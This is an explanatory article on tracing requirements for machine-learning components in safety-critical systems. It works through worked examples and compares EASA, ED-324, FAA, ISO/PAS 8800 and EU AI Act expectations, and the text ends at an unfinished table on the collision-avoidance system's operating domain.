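# Tracing requirements for machine-learning components in safety-critical systems, from stakeholder expectations to verification reports

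## What requirements traceability is and why trained models strain it

Requirements traceability is the practice of recording where each requirement on a system came from and what became of it. Engineers rely on it most for safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, trains, cars and medical devices, whose failure can injure people. A requirement is a statement of something the system must do, or a property it must have, that is precise enough to check later. Each requirement has a permanent label, called a requirement ID, and a set of trace links, which are recorded connections to the need above it and the evidence below it. Each link has a stated type, such as "derives from" or "verifies".

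Requirements traceability developed around software that people write line by line. It works poorly for an ML component, meaning a trained model together with the data processing around it.

### One requirement from need to test

Take an invented syringe pump that feeds a drug to a hospital patient.

| Item | ID | Content | Trace link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder expectation | SE-4 | A nurse must learn that a syringe is running out in time to replace it | |
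| System requirement | SYS-12 | The pump shall sound an alarm when five minutes of drug or less remain at the current flow rate | derives from SE-4 |
| Software requirement | SW-31 | The software shall set the alarm flag when remaining volume divided by flow rate is 300 seconds or less | derives from SYS-12 |
| Code | `check_time_left` | A short function that does the division and the comparison | implements SW-31 |
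| Test | TST-31 | 10 ml at 150 ml per hour (240 seconds): flag set. 20 ml at the same rate (480 seconds): flag not set | verifies SW-31 |

Engineers usually draw this work as a V. The left arm shows them turning needs into system requirements and then software requirements, and the bottom is where they write the code. The right arm shows them testing the software against SW-31, then the assembled pump against SYS-12, and finally the pump on a real ward against SE-4.

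The right arm covers both verification, which checks that the pump meets its written requirements, and validation, which checks that those requirements describe a pump fit for its purpose. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes this as the difference between building the system correctly and building the right system. Suppose nurses on a busy ward need eight minutes to fetch and fit a new syringe. The pump passes TST-31, but its alarm comes too late for them. The pump has passed verification but failed validation because of a fault in SYS-12.

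### What the links are for

According to *Advancing Trace Recovery Evaluation* (2016), a software-engineering thesis, several development standards required trace records by the 1980s, yet in 1994 Gotel and Finkelstein still found no common definition of requirements traceability. They proposed defining it as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", forwards and backwards, from its origins to its use in the field and through every revision.

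NASA's *SWE-052* now requires project managers to maintain traceability links that people can follow in both directions. For software in classes A to C, these links connect higher-level requirements to software requirements, and software requirements to hazards, design components, verification and recorded defects. They also connect each design component to its code. Classes D and F need fewer links, and none to design or code.

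Following the pump's links downwards shows which needs nobody implemented. If the ward also asked for a way to mute the alarm, and nothing is linked beneath that expectation, the mute function was left out. Following the links upwards shows which functions nobody asked for. NASA calls these "orphans". If a routine sends dosing data to an outside server and has no requirement above it, the team must decide whether the pump needs it and, if so, write the missing requirement.

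The links also help engineers judge what a change affects. When the hospital wants ten minutes' warning instead of five, whoever edits SYS-12 can follow the links to SW-31, the function and the test, which all need another look. Fourth, the links help the assessor, who took no part in the project and can pick any requirement and ask to see the evidence for it.

A traceability link proves little by itself. In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) describe the typical trace from code as a comment in which an engineer types the requirement ID above a function. They see it as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument, since it at least makes someone think about why the code is there. Links also become outdated. *ReqToCode* (2026) points out that they usually sit in a requirements tool, apart from the code, so a developer can delete the function behind a requirement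 without any warning from the tool. It also cites a study of 55 practitioners by Ruiz and colleagues, in which tracing still had a reputation as costly manual work.

### What breaks when training replaces programming

Unlike the pump's function, a neural network that decides whether a camera image contains a stop sign follows a rule that nobody wrote. Engineers collect labelled images, choose a network design and run a training procedure, which adjusts the network's weights (often millions of numbers) until its answers match the labels well enough.

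According to the National Academies, a machine-learning component's training examples are its specification. No team can collect every possible image, so this specification always has gaps, and safety depends on the assumption that the network behaves on inputs between its examples much as it does on the examples themselves. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has responded by adding a second V, for data and training, to the usual V-shaped development process, making it W-shaped.

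A model's weights cannot fill the role of code in a requirements trace. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on. A single weight therefore affects the model's outputs for many different images. Nobody can pick out the weights that implement "recognise a stop sign in rain" and label them with a requirement ID. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, count this among the main obstacles to approving such systems for aircraft.

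In conventional avionics, engineers refine requirements until a programmer could write the code from them without further information. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that this is generally impossible for the functions people give to neural networks. If engineers could refine "recognise obstacles in urban traffic" that far, they could program it directly and would not need a network. Trace links for a network therefore have to end in the data and the training set-up.

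Trained models most impair the search for functions nobody asked for. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that had learned to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear. No requirement mentioned snow, yet a reviewer could have read all of the code without finding any that lacked a requirement, because the rule existed only as a pattern across the weights. Changes are hard to contain for the same reason. Increasing the pump's warning time from five minutes to ten alters one constant, whereas retraining the sign detector on more pictures of wet roads can alter every weight, which can change its outputs for images taken in sunshine.

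### Why a single test can cover all the code

Conventional projects have another way of catching unrequested functions, called structural coverage. Testers run the tests derived from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. One such measure, statement coverage, is the share of statements that run at least once. If none of these tests reaches a statement, then either a test or a requirement is missing, or the statement serves no documented purpose.

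Guidance for the most critical avionics software sets a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses the example "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". In the first test, the first condition is true, the second false and the third true, so the decision is true. Each later test switches one condition from the test before it. Switching the first condition makes the decision false, switching the second makes it true again, and switching the third makes it false. These four tests achieve full MC/DC.

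Statement coverage is of little use for a neural network because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, one test case can bring it to 100%. A conventional program encodes much of its logic in branches, so different inputs take different paths through the code, and an untested path is easy to spot. A typical network runs every image through the same fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. Aravantinos and Diehl observe that training changes the values in memory but not the code. The network distinguishes a stop sign from a billboard by the size of the numbers it computes, which statement coverage doesn't measure.

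Many networks contain one simple branch, the activation function, which replaces negative sums with zero. A single image sends thousands of sums through that branch, some positive and some negative, so the first test will normally exercise both outcomes.

In the experiments in *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly picked inputs ran 100% of the code lines for every network but never activated more than 34% of a network's neurons, and no more than 1.5% in the networks for ImageNet, a large photo collection. *DeepXplore* proposed the share of neurons activated, called neuron coverage, as a better measure of testing than code coverage. A neuron counts as covered only if its output exceeds a set threshold.

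Sun and colleagues pointed out that a few training images can push neuron coverage to 100%, and they designed stricter measures modelled on MC/DC. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tested one of these measures in a small trial with a single image classifier. For 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, it compared coverage with the share of adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly so that the network errs. The correlation was −0.54, but it should have been positive if high coverage identified the test sets that expose errors. Five other structural measures had also shown no clear positive link. The share of adversarial images is only a rough proxy for the quality of a test set, but these results suggest that an assessor can't rely much on a high coverage figure.

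### Statistical and systematic failures

If the pump's alarm function fails a single test, it has a defect. Aravantinos and Diehl write that a neural network can't be expected to pass every test, because the tasks people give to networks do not allow perfect answers. Networks therefore have error rates, which can make their behavior seem random.

It does not. A model that has stopped learning is deterministic, as Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains: the same image produces the same answer every time, right or wrong. (Large language models are a partial exception, because they usually add random choices while generating text.) The rate comes from outside the model, from how often each input turns up in use. Pai's definition amounts to

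P(failure) = Σ e(x) · p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, e(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and p(x) is the probability of meeting x. Only p(x) involves chance.

Invented figures for the stop-sign detector illustrate the consequence. The two right-hand columns give the share of a car's images that fall under each condition on two different routes.

| Condition | Signs missed in that condition | Route A | Route B |
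|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.5% | 90% | 81% |
| Rain | 2% | 9% | 9% |
| Low sun behind the sign | 90% | 1% | 10% |
| **Signs missed overall** | | **1.5%** | **9.6%** |

The weights are identical on both routes, but the failure rate on route B is more than six times as high. Ordinary software has the same property. As Zhao (2026) stresses in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, two people can run the same program and face different chances of failure because one of them encounters the triggering inputs more often.

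ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, separates random hardware errors, which follow a probability distribution, from systematic errors, which have a definite cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing or a similar factor can remove. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that the standard deals only with systematic errors in software. Every wrong answer from a fixed network is systematic in that sense, so this vocabulary could be misread as ruling out failure rates as a way to judge the network.

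Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, had already answered that argument for conventional programs. They wrote that "systematic" describes how a fault becomes a failure, in that the same input in the same state will always cause the failure, but not when failures occur in use. Failures are unpredictable because nobody knows all of a program's faults or future inputs, so probability is the right way to describe them. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, find the case for using probability even stronger for learned components, because faults very probably remain after development and good methods exist for estimating how often inputs will trigger them.

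For trained models, a narrower distinction between statistical and systematic failures is more useful than the one in the standards. A statistical failure is an error of a kind that engineers expect at some rate and judge by that rate, such as an occasional missed sign in clear daylight, where the images have nothing obvious in common. A systematic failure recurs whenever certain conditions arise, because of a fault in the data, the model or the specification. The low-sun misses are systematic, perhaps because the training set held almost no such images. Engineers need to find and fix their cause even if the overall rate of 1.5% on route A is within the permitted limit, but they don't need to do this for daylight misses that stay within their own limit.

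Engineers cannot tell from a single error which kind it is. The boundary between the kinds also depends on what they know, since the low-sun misses would look random until somebody sorted the images by the sun's position.

### The operational design domain and its slices

A failure rate is meaningful only for stated operating conditions. The conditions a system is designed for, such as weather, road type or altitude, are its operational design domain (ODD). Pai treats the ODD as a description of the model's possible inputs and wants it to include how often they occur, which supplies the p(x) in his formula. The stop-sign example from Kläs and colleagues uses "public streets in Germany" as the domain. Test results from that domain do not predict the component's performance if Germany redesigns its signs or the car crosses into France. For the share of use outside the domain, Kläs and colleagues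 assume the component always fails.

Inside the domain, engineers divide the conditions into slices, such as rain or low sun, and measure performance on each one. An average over all conditions can hide weak slices, because ordinary training minimises the average error and tends to increase accuracy on common cases by allowing mistakes on rare ones. The National Academies conclude that current ML components fall short of safety-critical standards partly for this reason, and call for verified accuracy throughout the domain. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) argues for basing slices on the ODD. Safety engineers already think in those terms, and developers can use a weak slice to decide which data to collect or to give more weight in training.

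Trace links can also point to slices. "The detector shall miss no more than 2% of stop signs in rain" can carry a requirement ID, with one link to the rain images in the training data and another to the test results on rain images, although no weight in the network corresponds to it. The method finds only faults that show up under the conditions somebody thought to list. Slices by time of day or distance from the camera could have left the bear classifier's fault hidden, and exposing it would have required a slice of bears without snow.

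## What regulators and standards ask the record to show

An assessor will judge the links between requirements, slices and test results, so a team needs to know early what the assessor will ask for. This varies by industry, and the documents that set it out differ in legal force. The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its documentation rules will not apply to safety components in products until August 2028. European aviation guidance gives the most detailed instructions on tracing, but it isn't binding in itself. Carmakers have a voluntary specification, and the joint American and European standard for aviation is still a draft.

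### The W-shaped process

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024) describes what the agency expects from anyone seeking approval for a machine-learning system in aviation. It covers systems that assist a human (Level 1) and systems that work in a team with a human (Level 2). Its central idea is learning assurance, which means showing that the developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training, much as they would for errors in code.

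The work follows the W-shaped process, which came out of a 2020 project between EASA and Daedalean, a company developing a visual landing system. A diagram in their *CoDANN II* (2021) shows the steps in order. On the first downstroke of the W, engineers pass system requirements to the ML component, collect and prepare data, decide how the model will learn, and train it. On the first upstroke, they test the trained model on data it has not seen. On the second downstroke, implementation, they turn the trained model into an inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. On the last upstroke, they verify the inference model, independently check the data and training work, and then verify the requirements on the component and on the whole system.

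Models are trained on powerful computers, and converting one to run on an aircraft can change its answers slightly, for example by storing numbers with fewer digits. A requirement to miss no more than 2% of stop signs in rain would therefore need one test result for the trained model, under EASA objectives LM-09 and LM-10, and another for the converted (inference) model, under IMP-08 and IMP-11. A result is of little use to an assessor unless it is labelled with the version tested.

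When the trained model falls short, the team revises the data or the training settings and retrains it. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test data, in which case the team needs a new, independent test set.

### EASA's objectives on capturing requirements

Issue 02 describes this step as the "capture and unique identification" of every requirement needed to design and build the component, so each requirement must have an ID. Objective DA-02 states that "the applicant should capture the following minimum for the AI/ML constituent requirements" and lists safety, information security, functions, operation, interfaces and other properties such as scalability. Operational requirements include monitoring for inputs from outside the ODD during use.

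Under DA-03, the applicant defines the parameters of the component's ODD and traces them to the matching parameters of the system's operational domain, where these exist. The two domains can differ because a camera adds parameters such as blur and contrast, and because the model may work only in better weather than the aircraft is allowed to fly in. System engineers can use a trace link between the two weather ranges to identify the conditions they must handle by other means.

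Under Objective DA-04, the applicant writes data requirements that cover origin, labelling, accuracy, completeness and representativeness, the independence of the training and test sets, and the ability to trace data from its source through every processing step.

Under Objective DA-07, the applicant "should validate each of the requirements captured under" the preceding objectives. Here, validation means that experts review the requirements for correctness and completeness, including the ODD ranges and how they depend on each other. Issue 02 also uses the word in "validation data set", the data engineers use to compare candidate models during training. A log entry containing only the word "validated" could refer to either activity.

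EASA pays special attention to derived requirements, which come from a design choice rather than a higher-level requirement. Suppose the engineers of the stop-sign detector choose a network that accepts only small images. Distant signs shrink to a few pixels, so the engineers add a requirement that a sign must be at least 20 pixels wide. No driver or regulator asked for this, and in a requirements tool it looks like one of NASA's orphans. But it limits how far ahead the car can recognise a sign, and therefore the distance left for braking.

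DA-08 therefore calls for evidence that "all derived requirements generated through the learning assurance processes" have reached the system engineers and the people doing the safety assessment. DA-09 calls for "evidence of the validation of the derived requirements" and of any effect they have on safety or on the system's requirements. According to Issue 02, derived requirements can come from the ODD parameters, the data requirements, the choice of model, the training requirements and the implementation. An ML component may well have more derived requirements than a conventional one.

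### Thresholds and complete verification

An acceptance threshold is the value, fixed before testing, that a metric must reach for a requirement to count as met. EASA does not set these thresholds, because the right values depend on the use. Under LM-02, applicants must define and document their own "acceptable levels" for metrics such as robustness and stability, along with the performance they expect on the training, validation and test data.

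LM-04 is harder to satisfy. Under it, applicants should give "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning a limit on how much worse the model could do in service than it did in development. One classical bound that EASA cites is

gap < √( (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

where N is the number of training examples, d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex a pattern the chosen type of model can fit, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Take ten million training images, a VC dimension of one million and a δ of 5%. The formula gives a gap of about 0.55, so a model with 1% errors in training is guaranteed only to make fewer than 56% in service. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It points instead to bounds calculated from test results, which don't depend on the model's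 complexity but require a large separate test set.

On verification, DA-10 is short: "Each of the captured AI/ML constituent requirements should be verified." Issue 02 recommends deriving tests from the requirements and then analysing whether the test cases cover every requirement. Its last check on the trained model is LM-16, under which "The applicant should confirm that the trained model verification activities are complete." EASA expects this to include

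- correct test procedures and results, with a justification for every discrepancy;
- a verification method for each requirement;
- performance results that cover all pairs of ODD parameters;
- stability results, meaning tests with slightly disturbed inputs, across the whole ODD.

IMP-12 repeats most of this for the component as implemented.

Covering pairs is a compromise. If an ODD has five parameters with four ranges each, there are 1,024 full combinations but only 160 pairs of ranges, and one test image can cover ten of those pairs. Full pair coverage ensures a result for rain with low sun, but not necessarily for rain, low sun and a tilted sign together. The applicant also chooses how finely to divide each parameter, and a coarse division makes full coverage easy to reach. Even so, an assessor can learn more from this criterion than from code coverage, because it refers to conditions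 that the aircraft or car will actually meet.

None of these objectives requires a link from a requirement to particular weights. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that requirements passed down level by level may not fully describe what a machine-learning model does, and that the model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and training. Issue 02 accordingly places the lower end of the tracing chain in the data and training. Applicants should be able to trace each data set to its source (DM-07) and keep the data sets and data-processing tools under version control (CM-01).

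### From guidance to European aviation rules

Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper states that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", but EASA can still apply its concept papers to a particular project. For instance, EASA's special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) adds machine-learning terms to two existing requirements for small aeroplanes and names the first issue of the Concept Paper as advisory material. An applicant who receives such a condition has to deal with the guidance, whatever its general status.

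On 10 November 2025 EASA proposed general rules in Notice of Proposed Amendment NPA 2025-07. Its full title, given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), lists detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. The draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), both supervised learning, which uses labelled training examples, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled ones. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

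EASA's terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Concept Paper Issue 02 as the basis. A team starting a project now can therefore organise its records around the Issue 02 objectives with some confidence, though their numbering and wording may change before the rules are final.

The next version of the guidance, Proposed Issue 03, is also a draft. EASA (2026) released it in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules. It also adds Level 3, advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Issue 02 remains the finished text for Levels 1 and 2.

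EASA limits which ML components it will consider. Aviation engineers grade equipment by the harm its failure could cause, from assurance level A, for failures that could destroy the aircraft, to level D, for minor effects, and E, for none. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will at first accept no ML components with parts at level A or B. Issue 02 restricts unsupervised learning to level D and its equivalents, and excludes models that continue to learn in service.

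### The draft joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

Regulators in the United States and Europe accept a single standard, DO-178C, for conventional avionics software. Since 2019, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe have been working on a counterpart for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

According to the slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, with a model that stops learning before it enters service, and only up to assurance level C. Applicants can't use it for a component that the safety assessment puts at level A or B. It also excludes information security and human factors. Applicants who use the standard set system-level requirements for performance, data quality and process, and follow a W-shaped path similar to EASA's.

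According to the slides, a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which resembles the logic of ordinary software. They also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", so a model can miss a single sign and still qualify as long as it meets its thresholds.

The committee planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026, after a first SAE ballot that produced about 1,800 comments, but missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The target for the supporting information and worked use cases is June 2027. Applicants can't yet claim compliance with ED-324, and anyone using a draft should record which version they used.

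### The FAA's six characteristics

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no counterpart to EASA's list of objectives. It settles new questions project by project in issue papers, which record how one applicant will show compliance. It has reservations about how heavily ED-324 focuses on the development process. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, in technical meetings with industry, has named six engineering characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each characteristic and provide specific evidence that the deployed system meets those requirements.

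The examples below are invented, for a tool that recommends a cruising altitude to a pilot.

- Precision is how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data. Example: the recommendation matches the reference altitude in 99% of cases.
- Behavior covers the outputs for inputs inside the ODD, which are intended, and outside it, which are not. Example: the tool gives no recommendation when the aircraft's weight is outside the permitted range.
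- Expected error is a statistical measure of the error when the model makes new predictions. Example: no more than 2% of recommendations on new flights are off by over 1,000 feet.
- Level of confidence is a quantitative assessment of how good the calculated output is. Example: the test data support that 2% figure with 95% confidence.
- Sensitivity is the change in the output when an input changes slightly. Example: a 1% change in weight moves the recommendation by 1,000 feet at most.
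- Data completeness means that the modelling data cover all valid input values. Example: the data include every permitted combination of weight and temperature band.

These six fit a requirements trace well because each can become a numbered requirement with a metric and a test. They do not specify where the values for those metrics come from, and an applicant would still have to link each value to a safety need.

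These examples are based on a real tool, Recommended Cruise Level, from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. It suggests the best altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins chose it as a trial partly because the stakes are low, as the pilot makes the decision and the function is at level D.

Collins began with a three-part white paper that described the network and its ODD, the training data and how the company had collected and prepared them, and the test results against the accuracy and reliability requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders for equipment. The FAA required the usual level of assurance for the network even though it was only one part of a larger program.

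This shows that a neural network can get through the existing American process, although one of the three people reporting the case, Cofer, works for Collins. It is less clear how far the method extends, because the network replaced an algorithm that presumably let engineers calculate the right answer for any test input. Nobody has such an algorithm for stop signs in camera images, so a perception system would need labelled data and a much stronger argument that the data are complete.

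### Cars: ISO/PAS 8800 and a stop-sign example

ISO/PAS 8800 is a voluntary specification for AI safety in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, gives a worked example for a traffic-sign detector. The specification leaves hardware faults and ordinary systematic faults to an older standard, ISO 26262. Another older standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function isn't good enough, such as when low sun blinds a camera.

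The specification requires each AI safety requirement to trace to a safety requirement passed down from the vehicle, an assumption, a critical scenario, something that could cause the component to perform badly, or the conditions that trigger the problem. A team that discovers the low-sun misses can therefore add a requirement for low sun and link it to that discovery. EASA would treat many such additions as derived requirements and send them to the safety assessment. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the team must also tell the vehicle's developers if the AI system doesn't fully meet its requirements or meets them only for some inputs.

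Hawkins derives three requirements for stop signs:

- SR1: the component detects a stop sign on the vehicle's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- SR2: where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- SR3: the system detects stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

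To derive SR1, engineers start with a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles of driving. They convert this into a probability of missing any one sign, then work out how many frames the car needs for a safe decision and how much distance it needs to brake. Hawkins describes these steps without figures, so readers can follow the method but can't check whether 95% is the right number.

SR1 is close to what an assessor would want because it specifies a metric, a threshold and the conditions under which it holds. SR2 could mean either that the component must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames, or that it must never report a false sign with more than 99% confidence. A model could meet one of these requirements and fail the other. SR3 specifies no rate, so taken literally, a single sign placed 1.3 metres from its true position would violate it. If such points were settled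 after the tests, the developer could choose the reading that passes.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, works at a higher level. Developers using it build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. Requirements like SR1 would support one part of that argument. The committee drafting ED-324 has also drawn on UL 4600.

### The EU AI Act

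Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to write technical documentation before selling the system or putting it into service, and to keep the documentation up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and contain at least the items listed in Annex IV.

Point 2(g) of that annex requires the provider to describe its test procedures and data, and its metrics for accuracy, robustness and compliance with other requirements. The provider must also include test logs and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The logs and reports must cover tests of changes that the provider planned in advance, an idea that the US Food and Drug Administration also uses for medical devices. Under point 4, the provider must explain why the chosen performance metrics suit the system. Article 9(8) requires testing against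 predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds, so the law allows for some errors, but providers cannot set the limit after seeing the results.

The Act requires documentation that connects the evidence to legal requirements, such as accuracy or human oversight, but not a trace link between each engineering requirement and its test. A provider with a full requirements trace could produce this documentation by also linking its top-level requirements to the legal ones.

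The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. A system on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

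The two sections of Annex I lead to very different duties. Medical devices are in Section A, where Article 11 applies directly. If the maker of the syringe pump replaced its alarm function with a trained model, then from August 2028 the maker would probably need dated and signed test reports, because the function exists to prevent harm and a drug pump needs independent assessment.

Aircraft and cars are in Section B. Only a handful of articles apply directly to them, and Article 11 is not one of these, as shown by the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The requirements of Articles 8 to 15 are to apply to these products through each sector's laws. In aviation, that is the purpose of NPA 2025-07, which EASA presents as its response to this part of the Act. The 2026 regulation also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and corresponding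 safety requirements are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The regimes compared

Every regime leaves the developer to set and defend the numerical thresholds. They differ more in how closely they prescribe the links.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Requirements capture | Trace links | Thresholds | Verification records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance, not binding in itself; basis for the draft rules in NPA 2025-07 | DA-02 to DA-05; validation under DA-07 | Component ODD to system domain (DA-03); derived requirements to safety assessment (DA-08, DA-09); data to source (DM-07) | Applicant sets acceptable levels (LM-02) | Every requirement verified (DA-10); completeness confirmed (LM-16, IMP-12) |
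| ED-324/ARP6983 | Unpublished draft; target 31 December 2026 | Requirements on the ML component, up to level C | W-shaped path from system requirements and back | Performance requirements set at system level | Checks of data sets, data processing and trained model against requirements |
| FAA | Agreed project by project in issue papers | Requirements on six characteristics | Specific evidence for each requirement | Applicant proposes, FAA agrees | Evidence about the deployed system |
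| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | AI safety requirements and a definition of the input space | To a vehicle requirement, assumption or scenario, or to the cause of a weakness | Developer derives them from vehicle safety analysis | Test results, with known weaknesses reported to the vehicle's developers |
| EU AI Act | Binding law; applies to Annex I Section A products from 2 August 2028, and to aircraft and cars only through sector rules | Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | From evidence to the Act's own requirements | Metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined before testing (Article 9(8)) | Test logs and dated, signed reports (Annex IV, point 2(g)) |

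## From stakeholder expectations to requirements on the ML component

Regulators leave developers to write their own requirements and justify the numbers in them. That work begins before anyone collects data. Engineers record what stakeholders need from the system, decide how to measure whether the system meets those needs, look for ways it could cause harm, and set limits on its operating conditions. They can decide what the ML component has to do only after completing these steps.

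In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried out a method from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) on PYCASX, a research system for preventing mid-air collisions. PYCASX receives the positions of nearby aircraft, works out whether one (the "intruder") is on a collision course, and advises the pilot to climb, descend or turn. The newest systems of this kind look up their advice in a precalculated table, which is hard to fit on current aircraft computers. PYCASX replaces the table with two neural networks, one for vertical and one for horizontal advice, which reproduce it in much less memory.

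### Recording each expectation and its owner

NASA's systems engineering handbook defines a stakeholder as any person or group that the project affects or that has a stake in it. The customer is always a stakeholder, and so are maintainers, trainers and the test team. Engineers collect their expectations through interviews, surveys and descriptions of how people will use the product, and sort them into needs, goals and objectives. A need describes one problem but not its solution. A goal states what the system must do about that need, and an objective sets a specific, measurable target. Every goal in the set must support a need, and every objective must support a goal.

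For PYCASX, an invented need might be that pilots about to hit another aircraft need a way to avoid it. The goal would be to tell them which manoeuvre to fly while they still have time to fly it. The objective, recorded as SE-2, could be that a pilot who follows the advice passes at least 500 feet from the intruder in 99.9% of simulated collision courses.

NASA then has the team write a concept of operations, which describes how the system will operate from the user's point of view, including when things go wrong. This often reveals missing expectations. For example, a scenario with two intruders leads the team to ask what the pilot should hear if avoiding one means flying towards the other.

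The measures of success also have to be in the stakeholder's terms. Pilots can judge whether 500 feet is enough, but not whether a network should agree with a table in 99% of cases, so the 99% figure belongs further down the chain of requirements.

Each expectation needs a recorded source and, once everyone agrees, a signature or other commitment. NASA calls the agreed set a baseline, and later changes to it require approval from both the stakeholders and the engineers. Passengers and people on the ground can't sign, so someone else, such as a safety manager, has to take responsibility for their expectations. Otherwise an engineer could relax one of them and nobody would have the job of objecting.

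### From hazards to the component's share of the work

The hazard analysis identifies what could go wrong, assesses the risk and finds a safeguard for each hazard. For a learned component, it must also identify specific wrong outputs. AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case around an ML component, requires this before its process starts. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, point out that errors differ in their consequences. For example, a car that reads a 40 mph sign as 70 is in more danger than one that reads it as 30.

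A network in PYCASX could fail to give advice when the pilot needs it, give advice too late, interrupt a safe flight, or send the aircraft the wrong way. Wrong-way advice is probably the worst, because it could turn a near miss into a collision. It would count the same as a needless warning in a single error rate, so the analysts write a separate system requirement, SYS-9: the system shall not advise a manoeuvre towards the intruder. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deciding how much risk is acceptable by comparing with an existing system, consulting safety standards, or asking experts and users.

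Engineers next divide the system into functions. In PYCASX these are sensing the aircraft, choosing the advice and announcing it. Only choosing the advice involves machine learning. Under AMLAS, the requirement allocated to the component at this point must not depend on the technology used to implement it. SYS-9 meets this condition because it would apply equally to a lookup table.

Other parts of the system can reduce what is required of the ML component. Safety Net adds a small lookup table that corrects the network, so that the two together reproduce the original table exactly. The network's error rate then affects how much memory the design needs, but not whether the advice is right. A human can also be a safeguard. PYCASX relies on the pilot to check that a manoeuvre is safe before flying it, though Hawkins and colleagues warn that such a check is weaker than it looks if people tend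 to trust the machine.

Carmakers use similar redundancy. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*. One described running several algorithms and sensors in parallel. Because they are unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian, each can have a less demanding requirement. This depends on their errors being independent. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same person in 0.01% of cases. If both miss the same people, such as those in dark clothing, the joint figure stays at 1%. Independence therefore needs a separate requirement, with evidence that it is met.

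### Refining the system's operating domain into the component's

EASA asks applicants to trace the component's ODD to the system's operating domain, but doesn't prescribe a method. Werner and colleagues begin with a table that lists every condition for the whole aircraft system, its range, and whether the domain includes it. They then decide which conditions matter to the component's function. They separate physical ranges from conditions, such as flight rules, that affect how often certain inputs occur.

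The next step is to convert the conditions into quantities the component actually receives. The team adds the characteristics of the sensors and looks for missing conditions in standards, existing data sets and a diagram of everything involved in an encounter. Experts review the result. Part of it, for the vertical network, looks like this:

| System's operating domain | Vertical network's ODD | Reason |
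|---|---|---|
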